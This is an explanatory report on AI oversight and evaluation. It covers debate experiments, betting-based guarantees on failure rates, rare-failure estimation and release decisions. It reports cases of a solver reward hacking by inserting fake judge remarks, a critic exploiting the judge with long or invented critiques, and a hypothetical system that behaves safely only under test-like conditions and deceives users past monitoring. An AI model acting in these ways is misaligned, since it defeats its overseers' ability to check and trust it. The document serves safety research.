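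The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the verdict on any particular answer may be wrong.

The assumption about training failed in a first small experiment. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on questions about long texts. The estimator's Brier score never improved steadily, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed near 50%. The smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim, and the 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed during training. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, and such small models with shallow debates hardly test it. But the experiment shows that ordinary training may not find a good estimator even when one exists.

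### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Simpler debates do help some judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the technology. In one comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead.

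| Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly improved people's judgments, but people were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant improvement, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with debate, though not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.068). In most settings, debate did not help AI judges nearly as much as it helped people.

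*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objections without checking them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. Five pairings are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because a critic cannot pass on knowledge it doesn't have.

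In these two studies, nobody had trained the debaters to win over the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. Each of 369 people read a debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers gave the tricks to the right and the wrong side equally often. They kept only debates in which the tricks had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger. But training a debater to win would also select for effective tricks.

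Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters on mathematics problems with known answers. A weaker model judged each solution without seeing the answers. When the solver trained without a critic, its scores rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. When it trained with a critic that gained whatever the solver lost, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

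| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy rose modestly. The more important result is that accuracy lasted, because a developer without the right answers would not know when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. This didn't happen with limits of up to 150 words, but Kenton and colleagues think players will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. When they made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and letting the solver reply helped the judge. Debate therefore gives the judge a second opponent, and the result depends on whether the two opponents' attempts to mislead it roughly cancel out.

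### One failure in 10,000

Bets on a failure rate settle one case at a time. If an evaluator says that a system fails in one case in 10,000, a share that pays $1 if "the system will fail in this case" proves true costs a hundredth of a cent, and anyone who thinks the rate is higher can buy one. These bets will expose a wrong rate, but only after a large number of cases have settled.

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failure in 500 independent trials is

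0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 500 trials | Chance of no failure in 30,000 trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | almost 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | almost 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 74% | 10 |

After 500 trials without a failure, the failure rate is known with 95% confidence only to be below about 0.6%, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. This limit is 60 times the rate the evaluator stated. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails in one case in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 580,000.

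Even a trader that knows the true rate may lose money over 500 trials. Suppose the evaluator states a rate of 1 in 10,000, the trader knows that the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and in each trial it bets 0.1% of its money on "fails" and the rest on "does not fail". There is a 61% chance of no failures, in which case the trader loses 36% of its money. Over 10,000 trials with ten failures, it multiplies its money more than a million times. Being unexploitable in the long run therefore forces the evaluator's rate towards the true one, but a test of 500 trials may end before any trader has made a profit.

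These figures assume that the trials are independent. If 500 trials are ten slight variations on each of 50 tasks, and the system either passes or fails all ten variations, they provide only as much evidence as 50 independent trials. The 95% limit is then about 6%. As with the linked claims about digits of pi, counting every trial separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

An evaluator that better-informed traders can't exploit must get more than the overall failure rate right. Suppose all the failures occur in very long conversations, which make up 1% of cases and fail 1% of the time. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. But if the evaluator uses that rate for every case, a trader that bets only on long conversations can buy shares for a hundredth of a cent that are worth a cent on average. To prevent this, the evaluator has to give long conversations their own rate,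 which is useful safety information that the overall rate doesn't show.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a failure with probability μ appears on average only once in 1/μ ordinary samples, so seeing a one-in-a-billion failure once would take about a billion samples. Such failures can still matter, because wide enough use makes improbable events almost certain, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes. A system that fails once in a million uses and is used a million times a day will fail about once a day.

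Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails by sampling from an altered version that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Suppose the altered version fails in one sample in ten, and each of these failures is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model then produces these failures with a probability of 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate this. But the altered version may never produce some kinds of failure that the original does. The estimate will then usually be too low, and it will be impossible to tell this from the samples.

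In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from a model's internal values. On small language models, both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues extrapolated from how much more dangerous the worst queries in a sample become as the sample grows. They could forecast some undesirable behaviours for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

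Newer methods steer the sampling while the model writes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but regularly move effort to unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the failure. Such a method might continue one of these outputs in two ways and count each continuation as half, to avoid overestimating the failure's probability. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal representations to recognise these outputs, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

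The ideal guide would give, at each point in the text, the probability that the failure will eventually occur. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out, this probability before the first word is the failure rate that researchers are trying to estimate. In practice, the guide only needs to be good enough to lead the sampling towards failures.

Another approach breaks the rare event into steps. If one output in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for four levels, the probability of reaching the last is 1 in 10,000, and no single step is rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses this idea to estimate how often a small chance of producing a particular word is realised. Its method approximates the model's internal values with a simpler distribution, and the resulting errors are mainly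 overestimates for rare events. For safety, this is the better direction to be wrong in, though it could make a safe system look dangerous. (The estimators that the Alignment Research Center is developing would avoid sampling altogether, but don't yet cover trained networks.)

The Brier score is a poor way to compare estimates of small failure probabilities because it barely penalizes large relative errors. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, an evaluator that states 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of ten, but its expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by only 0.0009², which is less than one in a million. An evaluator that states that failure is impossible scores only slightly worse. The paper therefore proposes other proper scores suited to small probabilities.

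### A release happens once

A betting guarantee helps least with the judgment "Releasing this system is safe." If the developer holds the system back, nobody finds out whether a release would have been safe, so the bet never settles. An evaluator that calls every system unsafe can therefore never lose a bet. If the developer does release the system, the bet may settle only after years, or after harm that makes winning it worthless. The bounded rational agents described earlier learn by occasionally testing a promise they doubt, but testing a promise of safety here requires releasing the system.

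A long-run guarantee does not protect a single decision. Even if a release is disastrous, a trader can gain at most a dollar per share from betting on it. A logical inductor's prices can also be absurd on finitely many days, and the day of the decision could be one of them.

The amount at stake in the bet also has little to do with the amount at stake in the decision. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and harm of 10,000 if it causes a disaster. It is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator states 1 in 100,000, but the best-supported probability is 1 in 1,000. A trader who knows this expects to gain only a tenth of a cent per share. But the developer goes ahead with the release, whose expected net loss is about nine times the hoped-for benefit.

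For judgments about safety, being correct is much more useful than being unexploitable, because the developer could then weigh the risk properly. It still doesn't make every release safe. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives each of 20 independent releases a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 18%.

Testing before the release settles many bets, but only about the test conditions. Suppose 0.1% of test users try to make the system misbehave and succeed one time in 20, and the system fails with other users once in 100,000 uses. The failure rate in testing is about 1 in 17,000. If 5% of users try to make the system misbehave after the release, the rate rises to about 1 in 400, even though the system behaves exactly as before. An evaluator that has stated a separate rate for each kind of user can recalculate the total, which is impossible from the overall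 rate alone, even if that rate was correct for the tests.

The problem is worse if the system itself behaves differently after release. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is safe everywhere and a 10% chance that it behaves safely only in conditions that resemble a test. Both hypotheses predict a clean record in testing, so the probabilities should still be 90% and 10% after 10,000 clean tests. No trader could have profited from any of the 10,000 bets, whether the right starting probability for the second hypothesis was 10% or 60%. More tests of the same kind will not help. The evaluator needs evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as results from tests that the system cannot tell from real use, or an understanding of how the system produces its behaviour.

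### What bets can reveal before a release

The betting test is still useful for a release because a team can apply it before anyone knows the truth, as in the coherence checks on language models. Suppose a safety team gives a 10% chance that a new system will try to deceive its users, a 20% chance that monitoring will miss the deception if it happens, and a 0.5% chance that the system will deceive its users unnoticed. The first two figures imply a 2% chance of unnoticed deception, four times the team's third figure, so the team can tell within a minute that at least one of the three must be wrong.

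The team could remove the contradiction by raising the last figure to 2% or by lowering the chance of attempted deception from 10% to 2.5%. If the launch date is near, the team will be tempted to do the second, so someone should ask for the evidence behind each figure before the team changes any.

Changes in estimates can also reveal a problem early. A single fall in a team's risk estimate from 8% to 1% before a launch is little evidence of a problem, because an estimate with the martingale property could fall that far up to 93% of the time. But suppose that over 50 projects, including the cancelled ones, the average estimate starts at 8% and ends at 2%. A trader could have profited by selling at the first estimate and buying back at the last. Either the first estimates were too high or the reviewers tend to explain risks away. A manager can discover this pattern before any of the 50 systems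 has caused harm, then have someone outside the teams examine the reviews.

When a model trains on an evaluator's scores, resistance to exploitation is also the property the evaluator needs most. The judges that agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers still rewarded bad answers once a model had trained against them. A developer can check for this weakness before using an evaluator by training a model against it on problems with known answers and seeing whether the model's accuracy falls as its scores rise. Testing the evaluator's accuracy only on ordinary answers would miss this weakness.
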